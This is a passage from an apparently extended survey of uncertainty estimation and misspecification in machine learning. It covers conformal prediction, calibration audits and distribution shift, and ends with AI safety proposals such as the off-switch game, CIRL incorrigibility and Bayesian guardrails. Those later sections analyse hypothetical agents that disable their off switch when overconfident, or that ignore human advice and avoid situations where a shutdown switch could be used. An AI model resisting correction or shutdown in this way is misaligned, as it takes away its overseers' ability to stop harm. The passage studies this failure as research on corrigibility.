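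In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) uses the trivia result to distinguish three kinds of information: what a model contains, what affects which answers it keeps, and what it can use when judging those answers. For example, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. The model may not be able to use the same information when it explicitly judges its answer.

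This matters for systems that discard any conclusion the model itself judges to be unjustified. In a hypothetical example from Agolli, an agent receives 1,000 warnings that its reasoning is faulty, and 900 of them are correct. Using an internal signal, the agent keeps 140 of its conclusions, of which 95 are well-founded. A separate self-assessment, which can't use that signal, is correct about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. It would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where it marks as unjustified a conclusion that the agent would keep, and 57 of those conclusions are well-founded. The self-assessment would therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it changed the outcome, despite being 92% accurate overall.

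Agolli recommends using the self-assessment to decide which conclusions to check, but not to delete them automatically. In the example, 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are faulty, so disputed conclusions are still worth investigating. However, Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet shown that a current system has both a useful internal signal and a self-assessment that can't use it.

### Do internal classifiers escape the limit?

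Internal classifiers do not contradict the two-worlds argument, because their training labels supply information about the truth. The argument applies again when someone uses the classifier on questions without labels.

Suppose researchers train a classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal activity, using labelled answers to trivia questions, and then use it on legal questions. The model's activity on the legal questions would be the same whatever the law actually said, and so would the classifier's scores. Anyone who trusts those scores has to assume that the activity that accompanied errors in trivia also accompanies errors in law. The labels therefore help detect errors in the subjects they cover, but using the classifier on other subjects requires an assumption that the labels can't confirm.

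Orgad and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a model's errors on each of ten data sets, then tested them on the others. Most did better than chance on the new tasks, but they rarely beat token probabilities, which need no labels. The classifiers transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A developer with labels for one set of medical questions may therefore get useful warnings on another, but would need to test the classifier before relying on it for legal reasoning.

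Access to the model's weights has a similar limitation. Wang proves that such access makes calibration error easier to estimate only if it narrows the possible calibration gaps to a family with a few unknown parameters. For example, if an analyst could show that the gap was the same at every level of confidence, a modest number of labels would be enough to estimate it. Without such a restriction, the analyst can inspect every weight and still not know how often the answers are right.

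What a better classifier could detect also depends on why the model is wrong. If the training text contained both a popular myth and its correction, the network may contain traces of the correction that a classifier can learn to detect. But if a country has changed its prime minister since the model's training ended, nothing in the network reflects the change. A classifier could learn that answers about current office-holders are often out of date, but it couldn't tell which countries have changed leaders.

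### Do models know what they can and cannot do?

Models also have trouble judging their own abilities and sometimes underestimate them. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 18 models answer a question, report that it was flawed, or report that it was beyond their abilities. Some questions were ambiguous, some lacked information, and some were hard but had a definite answer. The researchers counted a failure on a question with a definite answer as a limit the model should have recognised.

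Many models were better at recognising flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 for the first and 29.0 for the second. The scores combine the share of cases the model caught with how rarely it raised a false alarm.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On mathematics, a large Qwen3 model without extended reasoning scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits. The version with extended reasoning scored zero, though its accuracy was about the same (80.0% compared with 78.9%). Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may teach models to expect every problem to have a solution, so they blame their failures on the question. But such training does not always have this effect, since GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, scored 89.5 on the same tasks.

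*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20 models predicted their own failures hardly better than chance. This is weaker evidence because the models were rating how difficult exam questions would be for students and could see the correct answers. A model may expect students to struggle with a question it can easily answer.

A model's underestimate of its own knowledge can be as misleading as overconfidence. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) examines models' self-knowledge for financial *backtesting*, where analysts test a forecasting method on past events. If a model has already learned the outcomes, its forecasts will look better than they should. If it also underestimates its knowledge, an analyst who removes only the events it reports having learned about will miss others that should also be removed.

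Models can also misjudge their general ability. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, an overall measure of AI capability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest current line, gave themselves similar scores. Recent models generally underestimated their abilities.

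The models barely changed their estimates even when Variengien let them search the web and write code to test themselves. When the estimates did change, it was mostly because the models worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be more recent than that. Variengien labels the findings "Quick experimental results", so they need confirmation from a larger study. Variengien tentatively suggests that text about earlier, weaker models influences these estimates more than the models' own experience of solving hard tasks in training. If so, such estimates may lag furthest behind the models' actual abilities when those abilities are improving fastest.

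## What outside information makes an uncertainty estimate valid?

If we have the correct answers for a random sample of the cases where a model will be used, we can make its error bars valid on average, even if the model is badly wrong. Making them valid for each individual case, or keeping them valid after the cases change, requires further assumptions.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any model's predictions into intervals with a known coverage rate. The simplest version has four steps:

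1. Set aside some labelled cases, say 999, that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each of them.
3. Sort the errors and take the 950th smallest, q.
4. For each new case, report the model's prediction ± q.

If the new case comes from the same process as the 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, whatever the model. The error therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome.

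In the straight-line example, the model is a flat line at 1/3 and the truth is a U-shaped curve. A learner that treats the noise level as known would report 95% prediction intervals of ±0.196, which contain only about 38% of new outcomes. Conformal prediction widens the intervals to about ±0.585, so they contain 95%.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and inputs. With 999 calibration cases, actual coverage usually stays within 1.4 percentage points of 95% from one calibration set to another. It varies far more across inputs. The interval contains more than 99% of outcomes at x = 0 but only 21% at x = ±1, where the outcomes average 1 and the interval ends at 0.918.

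The guarantee does not hold if new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration data. At x = 2 the outcomes are close to 4, but the interval still ends at 0.918, so it contains none of them. A larger calibration set with x between −1 and 1 would give the same interval.

### Coverage for each input

No useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at every x without assumptions about the process. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this as a theorem for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact value of x repeats. Vovk and, separately, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved earlier versions. If a method has 95% coverage at each x for every possible process, its interval at any x must include any given value of y at least 95% of the time. In the straight-line example, the interval at x = 0 would nearly always have to include a billion.

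The reason resembles the argument about the hidden bump in a flat curve. Suppose that the outcome is always a billion in a tiny region around x = 0, which receives one input in a million. The method's interval there must include a billion 95% of the time. But 99.9% of samples of 1,000 points contain none from this region, so they look the same as samples from a process without it. The method must therefore include a billion almost as often when no such region exists, and the difference approaches zero as the region shrinks.

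Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for achievable guarantees stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage for each individual case. One candidate is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if every miss fell in one such group, that group would still have at least 95% coverage. In the straight-line example, this widens the interval to ±0.76. Barber and colleagues proved that if the guarantee must hold for every group that large, however it is defined, essentially no method does better than this crude one.

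An analyst who names the groups in advance can do better by calibrating each one separately. If the analyst suspects that errors are larger near the ends, cases with x beyond ±0.9 get an interval of ±0.76 and the rest keep a narrower one. That suspicion is outside information. The guarantee still applies only to each group as a whole, and coverage at exactly x = ±1 is about 82%. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists other compromises, including a method by Zhang and Candès that approximates coverage for each input by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions.

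### Predicting the model's errors

*DEUP* trains a second model to predict the first model's squared error on held-out cases, then subtracts an estimate of the noise variance. The result estimates the squared gap between the first model's prediction and the truth. In the straight-line example, the squared error at x = 0 averages 0.121 and the noise variance is 0.01. The difference is 0.111, the square of the full gap of 1/3. An ensemble of straight lines would show almost none of this gap, because all its members would be nearly flat.

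The noise estimate also has to come from outside the first model. If the analyst can measure y twice at the same x, half the squared difference between the two measurements averages 0.01, the true noise variance. A network's own noise estimate would not work because it already includes the squared gap. Subtracting it would leave nothing. When no good estimate is available, *DEUP* recommends subtracting nothing, which overstates ignorance.

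The error predictor can itself be misspecified. If it is also a straight line, it will be flat, because the squared errors are symmetric around x = 0. It will put the squared gap at 0.089 everywhere, although the gap is 0.444 at x = ±1. There are also no held-out errors to learn from at x = 2, so two flexible error predictors could fit the held-out errors equally well and still disagree there. One might continue the upward trend and predict an error of about 3.7, which is right, while the other might level off at about 0.7.

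In an experiment with photographs, *DEUP* trained its error predictor on deliberately created unfamiliar cases. The main model learned to recognise ten kinds of object. The researchers also fitted temporary models with some kinds of object left out, and trained the error predictor on those models' errors on the omitted kinds. On test photographs of house numbers, the predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual error, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. The two methods tied at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The approach relies on house numbers being unfamiliar in much the same way as the omitted objects. *DEUP* gives no coverage guarantee and leaves the theory of its behaviour under misspecification to future work.

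Conformal prediction can provide the missing guarantee. The analyst takes fresh held-out cases, divides each error by its predicted typical size, then sorts the ratios. The interval for a new case is wide where the predicted errors are large. The table compares this interval with the fixed one, assuming an error predictor that is accurate between −1 and 1.

| x | Fixed interval | Coverage | Scaled interval | Coverage |
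|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.585 | 99% | ±0.55 | 99% |
| ±0.5 | ±0.585 | 100% | ±0.21 | 89% |
| ±0.9 | ±0.585 | 86% | ±0.77 | 100% |
| ±1 | ±0.585 | 21% | ±1.07 | 100% |

Fixed and scaled intervals both contain 95% of outcomes overall, however poor the error predictor is. A good error predictor raises the lowest coverage at any x between −1 and 1 from 21% to about 89%. With the flat error predictor, the scaled interval would equal the fixed one.

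### Posteriors that keep their spread

The posterior of a wrong model usually narrows onto one hypothesis as data accumulate. Lowering the learning rate, which gives the data less weight, widens the posterior, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the variance of every parameter. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose choosing the posterior by how well it predicts.

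An ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over hypotheses θ that minimises

Σ average over Q of [−log p(yᵢ | θ)] + divergence of Q from the prior

The new posterior minimises

Σ −log [average over Q of p(yᵢ | θ)] + divergence of Q from the prior

where the sums run over the data. The only change is the order of the logarithm and the average. The ordinary version scores each hypothesis separately and averages the scores, while the new one scores the combined prediction.

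The learner that thinks a fair coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time shows the effect. Under the ordinary score, its average loss approaches 0.837 per toss however it divides its belief between the two hypotheses, so chance determines which one it ends up favoring. Under the new score, dividing its belief evenly gives a loss of 0.693, while being certain of either hypothesis still gives 0.837. The learner therefore divides its belief evenly and correctly gives each toss a 50% chance of heads.

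McLatchie and colleagues prove that the predictions become calibrated with enough data if some average of the hypotheses matches the truth. Otherwise they generally do not. Even when the condition holds, the predictions may be calibrated only across all values of x together, not at each one. Suppose a learner fits only flat lines to the U-shaped data, with the noise known, so it predicts y without using x. After 10,000 points, its ordinary posterior for the line's height has a standard deviation of 0.001. The prediction-oriented posterior instead approaches a spread of heights between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. Combining those heights reproduces the overall distribution of y exactly. The resulting 95% interval, from about −0.12 to 0.98, contains 95% of outcomes overall but only 44% of those at x = ±1.

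A persistent spread shows that no single hypothesis fits, but it doesn't show why. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 golf putts, and their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. They suggest there may be two groups of golfers. But in 2002 Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan had fitted these data well with a single curve derived from the geometry of the ball and the hole. The two peaks may therefore appear because the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

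White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, tested the approach on straight lines fitted to curves. They generated 40 points between x = 0 and x = 2 from

y = 2xᵖ + 1 + noise with standard deviation 0.4

and raised p to make the curve bend more. The width of the ordinary posterior depends only on the x values, the noise and the prior, so the bend cannot affect it. At x = 2, the 95% interval for the line's height is about ±0.24 for every p, although with p = 2 the best line misses the curve there by about 1.3. The prediction-oriented intervals widened as p increased and were broad enough to include the data.

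White and colleagues conclude that the method adapts to the degree of misspecification, but their main version does so only indirectly. It scores all 40 points jointly, as if they were one observation, so a poor fit lowers the probability of every line by the same factor and leaves the spread unchanged. The spread can respond only to how far the best line is from the prior. Scoring each point separately, which they treat as an approximation, allows a poor fit to affect the spread. With p = 2, the variances of the slope and intercept add up to about 0.026 in the ordinary posterior, 0.435 with joint scoring and 1.956 with separate scoring.

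The method also takes more computation. With 100 random draws of the slope and intercept, estimates of the prediction-oriented loss were off by as much as 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the ordinary loss. Reliable estimates took about 10,000 draws, which is too many if each one requires a slow physical simulation. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) show how to use standard sampling software instead (*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*). Their method draws a group of m parameter values at a time and scores the group's average prediction. For a given data set, the error of this approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/m.

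### How many labels does an audit need?

An auditor can use labels to set an upper limit on how often a model is wrong. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers contain no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake in over 95% of such samples. This works because each answer is either right or wrong, so a rare case can change the error rate only by its own frequency. A rare case can change an average income, by contrast, by any amount.

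Checking a model's confidence takes many labels when errors are rare. Suppose a model is 99% confident in every answer, and an auditor wants to know whether it is wrong 1% or 2% of the time. With 100 labels, the auditor would expect to find about one mistake or about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 labels, the expected counts are about 10 and about 20, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. If the model is 99.9% confident, distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 10,000 labels.

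Most models express many levels of confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy may differ from one level to the next. Wang assumes that this gap changes by at most L times any change in confidence. The auditor sorts m labelled answers into B groups by confidence. Within a group the gap can vary by about L/B, and the random error in the group's accuracy is about √(εB/m), where ε is the model's error rate. Using more groups reduces the variation within each but increases the random error. The best compromise estimates the calibration error to within about

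(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang also proves that no method can do much better with randomly chosen labels, provided enough answers have confidence near 1 − ε. Futami and Fujisawa had already derived the cube-root dependence on m in 2024, but not the dependence on the error rate. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, with an error rate of 16% and L = 1.4, the formula gives about 0.025, compared with a standard error of 0.003 for the model's accuracy on the same questions.

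For a fixed precision, the formula requires fewer labels as errors become rarer. Audits become harder only because more accurate models need a more precise estimate, since a gap of one percentage point matters more for a model that is wrong 1% of the time than for one that is wrong 20% of the time. Estimating the calibration error to within the error rate ε takes about L/ε² labels, or 10,000 for a 1% error rate and L = 1. This is probably too pessimistic for accurate models, because the formula treats confidence as spread over a wide range. A roughly calibrated model with 1% errors must be close to 99% confident in most of its answers, which leaves the gap little room to vary, so the number of labels grows roughly as 1/ε, as in the simpler calculation above.

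Wang reports a much better rate, √(ε/m), for an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test. For MMLU this would be about 0.003 instead of 0.025. However, the proof assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot stay near zero over a wide range of confidence, so it does not cover a well-calibrated model. The better rate does hold for a model that is overconfident at every level, because its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and an auditor can estimate that difference at the better rate even by labeling randomly chosen examples. Wang's three test models seem to have been close to this case, since their calibration errors (0.12 to 0.26) were nearly as large as their error rates (0.16 to 0.27).

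Choosing which cases to label still helps when an auditor cares about a small group of them. If a model gives 9,900 answers with 99% confidence and 100 answers with 50% confidence, a random sample of 200 will include about two of the 50% answers. An auditor who chose which 200 answers to label could include all 100 of them.

### When the cases change

Labels are often available only for old cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tried to predict a model's accuracy on new cases without labelling any of them. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. Suppose a model is right on 80% of labelled photographs, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 80% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 65% of new photographs, the method predicts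 an accuracy of 65%. Across several kinds of shift, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also proved that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy on the new cases is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for them. If someone could find the accuracy of any classifier without labels, they could change a classifier's answer for one kind of input, see whether its accuracy rose, and repeat this until they had worked out the right answer for every kind. Any method that works without new labels must therefore rely on assumptions about how the cases changed, even if its designers don't state them.

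One such assumption is that only the frequency of the inputs has changed, not the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If the straight-line model now receives only inputs between 0.9 and 1, the coverage of its ±0.585 interval drops from 95% to about 55%. The analyst can restore 95% coverage by recalibrating on the held-out cases from that range, which widens the interval to ±0.76. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to such shifts in 2019 by weighting the held-out cases to match the new frequencies. Weighting cannot help at x = 2, because no held-out case is near it.

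Another possible assumption is that the frequency of each outcome has changed, but cases with the same outcome still look the same. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at the hospital where its developers tested it. At a second hospital it flags 24% of all patients. If s is the share of patients there who are ill, then

0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24

so s is 20%, and the classifier is right about 88% of the patients.

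But the second hospital may see milder cases, and the classifier may flag only half of its ill patients. If 35% of the patients are ill, it still flags 24% of all patients, but it classifies only 76% of all patients correctly. The number of flagged patients cannot show which of these two possibilities is true, but reliable diagnoses for a hundred randomly chosen patients at the second hospital usually would.

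## Is an AI that defers when uncertain safe if its model is wrong?

An AI that defers when uncertain is safe only if it is uncertain about what it is about to get wrong. If every hypothesis it can represent implies that a harmful action is good, it has no reason to defer, however unsure it is about other things. Several well-known safety proposals rely on an AI's own uncertainty, and most of their theorems assume that the truth is among the AI's hypotheses.

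### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its own off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

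Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

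Human mistakes weaken this result. The table adds a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

With these pay-offs, a robot that favours acting will wait only if its probability that the action is bad exceeds the human's error rate. If it is 99% confident that the action is good, it disables the switch. This can be the right choice. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot makes the same calculation when its confidence is unjustified, so it disables the switch then too.

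Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how strongly, on average, the human's decision responds to the action's value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As σ shrinks, the first term vanishes, but the second does not if the human sometimes errs. A misspecified learner's posterior usually narrows as it gets more data, so a robot with a wrong model can become harder to switch off as it learns.

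The paper warns that overconfident robots will be hard to correct and leaves misspecification to future work. It also points out that a designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then not be very useful.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes what happens when the robot's reward function contains a bug. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game.) The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

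In 10% of cases, a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky option at 2 + 52θ. The robot is still unsure about θ, but to the robot, the risky option is now worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe option, so it ignores the human's advice. Adding an off switch does not help, because shutting down is worth 0, and nothing the robot could learn about θ from a shutdown order would lower its value for the risky option below 2.

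The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 whenever θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all cases. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

so the human would be better off without the robot.

A small change in the robot's beliefs would restore its incentive to shut down when ordered. If the faulty robot gave the correct formula a probability of 10%, and thought that a human would order a shutdown by mistake only 0.5% of the time, then a shutdown order would make it about 91% sure that the minus sign was right and θ was 1. It would then expect continuing to be worth about −43, so it would shut down. The robot in Carey's example gives the correct formula a probability of zero, so human feedback can't raise it.

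Carey also considered forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then recommend the safe option and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about the switch will avoid situations where the human can use it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown fails if it can gain even a trivial reward by avoiding the switch, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

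Carey assumed the 10% figure and did not estimate how often such bugs occur. But an off switch is meant to work when other precautions have failed, so a guarantee that requires an error-free reward function is of limited use. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

Later work has found further conditions on the original result. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a robot may know that a patient needs an unusual drug and expect an uninformed doctor to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, and that getting it to do so is an unsolved problem. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent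 accepts changes to it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces uncertainty about preferences with a small fixed set of goals, which avoids Carey's sign error in a learned reward. The paper counts an off switch as functional if an order to switch off would in fact lead to a shutdown, but an agent with a wrong model of its switch could still misjudge whether the switch works.

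### Noticing that nobody's behaviour makes sense

A robot could try to detect an error in its model by checking how well the model predicts people. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot first follow human orders for a fixed number of steps. If its model predicted those orders well, the robot would start acting on its own judgement, and otherwise it would defer permanently.

Carey shows how this check can fail. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as a single action. The robot sees the human choose that action every time and predicts this perfectly. As in the telephone survey, its data cannot contradict its model, so it passes the test, starts acting on its own, and always performs the bad action.

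*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the check for misspecification continuous. It argues that robots that only track uncertainty about a person's goal compare their hypotheses without checking whether any of them is right. Its robot also estimates how well its hypotheses can explain the person's actions, and uses this estimate to decide how much to learn from those actions. The paper demonstrates the method on a seven-joint robot arm.

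Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its only hypotheses are that the person wants the cup kept low or away from their body. The person actually wants it kept away from a laptop and keeps pushing the arm aside. The robot should learn very little from these pushes if its best hypothesis predicts the direction of only 11 out of 20, but it can learn with confidence if that hypothesis predicts 19.

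This protects the robot from drawing false conclusions, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wants. It also has to work out whether the pushes fit poorly because the person is careless or because the person is careful but has a goal the robot can't represent. If the robot attributes the poor fit to carelessness, it will estimate a human error rate of about 45%. In the off-switch example, it would then wait only if it thought the action had more than a 45% chance of being bad. So a poor fit, which should make the robot more cautious, could make it less willing to accept correction.

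### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across these models is best.

For example, a delivery robot might have three models with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A new shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third, and the usual road is worth 0.6 in all three. With β = 90%, the robot considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut. With β = 97%, it considers all three and stays on the usual road.

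To avoid being stuck with familiar actions, the agent can hand a decision to a *mentor*, such as a human. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors. It asks for help if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the example, the robot might draw a world in which the mentor takes the shortcut and gets 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the robot's worst-case value of 0.6. With a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the robot would then ask 15% of the time. The agent also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

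Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks less and less often. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a chosen limit of complexity, the probability that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior weight of a "doomsday twin" of the true world. This twin is identical to the true world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. If w is 0.1%, reducing the probability to 1% takes a β of 99.999%.

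Both proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter allow every model that a computer program could simulate, a class they consider broad enough to make the assumption harmless, but nobody can compute the resulting agent's decisions. They also suggest that a long period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true model before the agent acts alone.

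The safety argument may hold under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. Suppose every model in the class, right or wrong, has a doomsday twin with a thousandth of its weight. A model and its twin make identical predictions until the event happens, so no data before then can change the ratio of their weights, and the twins together hold about 0.1% of the posterior. An agent with β = 99.95% therefore always considers at least one twin, even if all its models are wrong, and will not cause the event on its own.

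But this preserves only the ban on new kinds of events. A misspecified agent may still repeat harmful actions that have happened before, perform badly, or never stop asking for help. The ban also requires models that can distinguish a new event from earlier ones. If they represent a safe action and a dangerous one as the same, as in Carey's example, the agent will treat the dangerous action as familiar.

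Another approach makes assumptions about the mentor instead of the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting, the agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking ever more rarely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same measure of success, the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This standard is demanding, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The assumption about the mentor may be easier to defend than one about the whole world, but it can also be false.

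### A predictor that blocks risky actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates could give too little weight to the one who is right. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one, but relying on it could let a single implausible theory block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among sufficiently plausible theories.

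It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories. Suppose three theories with posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% put the risk of an action at 1%, 5% and 40%, respectively, and the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 10%.

| Method | Estimated risk | Decision |
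|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 1.75% | Allow |
| Highest plausible estimate, α = 0.05 | 5% | Allow |
| Highest plausible estimate, α = 0.005 | 40% | Block |

By the main theorem, the guardrail has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never underestimating the risk if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. If none of the theories is true, this guarantee no longer holds, and the theories that fit best may predict ordinary data well while badly underestimating a rare harm. If the true risk in the example is 60%, no choice of α will produce an estimate above 40%.

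The paper tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten options, which exploded if the reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail considered 1,024 theories with equal prior probability. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05/1024, or about 0.00005. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was near 1, it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

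*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this work by proposing a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would average over many theories instead of committing to one, and could block an action even if it is dangerous under only some plausible readings of its safety rules. This helps when one of the theories or readings is right, but, as with ensembles of reward models, averaging does not remove an error they all share.

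Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that a predictor could enable a serious, complex harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare, and training that never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions should have no particular tendency to produce them. Under further assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces one.

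The theorem measures both the predictor's errors and the resulting harm against the ideal Bayesian posterior, not against the real world. Bengio and colleagues state that this posterior may be mistaken if the model is misspecified, and that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. A wrong posterior can produce coordinated errors without any hidden goal. If none of its theories allows for a poison that acts after ten years, it will underestimate the danger in every question about that poison, and the theorem will still count a predictor that copies it perfectly as having no error.

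### Can a very broad class contain the truth?

Bengio and colleagues explicitly require realizability and defend it by pointing to the breadth of their hypothesis class. Their theories can be of any length and can use natural language, mathematics and computer code, which they argue is enough to express every known scientific model. Each additional bit of length roughly halves a theory's prior probability.

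For an ideal learner, this is a strong defence. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits more to describe than a false rival, so it starts at odds of about 10³⁰ to one against. If the true theory gives each observation twice the probability the rival does, 100 observations bring the odds to even.

Broadening the class of theories has a larger downside for a guardrail based on the worst plausible theory, because it can make the guardrail block harmless actions. If the truth's prior probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Suppose another theory agrees with the truth about everything so far but predicts disaster from some untried, harmless action. If it takes 20 more bits to describe, its probability stays at about a millionth of the truth's until someone tries the action. The guardrail would have to treat the theory as plausible and block the action. The 2024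 paper lists such excessive caution as an open problem. A long mentored period, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, would allow a larger α, but only if the class already included the true theory.

Real systems also cannot search such a class completely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares training to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, and acknowledges that some good theories may never turn up. It suggests at least giving the AI every theory that human scientists have proposed. If the system never considers a theory, it makes the same decisions as if that theory had a prior probability of zero, even if the mathematical prior includes it. More computation should reduce this problem, but the system cannot tell from its own estimates that the theory it needs is still missing.

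Even in a broad class of theories, the variables may not mean what users think they mean. Carey's robot could have had a perfect model of physics and still had the wrong sign in its reward function. Bengio and colleagues treat a related problem separately, by assuming that with enough data their predictor will not confidently misread the statements people ask about. They say developers should test this assumption.

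A richer hypothesis class is therefore less likely to be misspecified, which is a good reason to prefer one. But this does not justify applying the guarantee to a trained network that approximates the ideal learner.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

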